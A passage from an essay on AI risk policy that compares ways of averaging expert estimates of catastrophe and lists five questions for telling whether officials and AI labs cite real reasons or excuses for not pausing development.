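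The plain average would be about 2%, which is nearer the truth but still too high. A geometric average, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, would be about right in this case. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the plain average is 5.05% and the geometric average is 1%. The geometric average is suited to cases where specialists are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, while the plain average is better if one of two incompatible theories is true and nobody knows which.

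Averaging the estimates doesn't justify inaction, though. The mean answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18.3%. Its question was broader than Hubinger's estimate, but a government that averaged such views would hardly end up near zero. If Trump's remark about a hoax guides federal policy, his government is acting on one of the lowest estimates available, which has the same fault as acting on the highest.

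### Telling a reason from an excuse

Since conduct alone is ambiguous, critics can learn more by asking the speaker questions whose answers would differ for a reason and an excuse:

1. *What evidence would change your policy?* Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't. If that is his real reason, he should be able to say whether he would support a pause that China had joined and inspectors could verify. Amodei should likewise be able to name the test results that would make Anthropic stop.
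2. *Would your conduct be different if your estimate were five times higher?* Someone who races at 10% because a rival might win should have a limit above which winning isn't worth it. If the answer would be the same at 50%, the estimate isn't doing any work.
3. *Do you support the rule when it binds your rivals too?* A company that cites competition and then opposes a law covering all its competitors needs another explanation.
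4. *Did you give the reason before you needed it?* Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whatever its competitors did, and in 2026 it cited competitors as the reason for dropping the promise. It may have learned in between that rivals wouldn't follow its example. But it had rivals when it made the promise.
5. *What are you doing about the obstacle?* Someone who blames rivals can work for an agreement with them, someone who blames ignorance can pay for research, and someone who blames public opinion can say in public what they say in private. A person who names the same obstacle every year and does nothing to remove it probably finds it useful.
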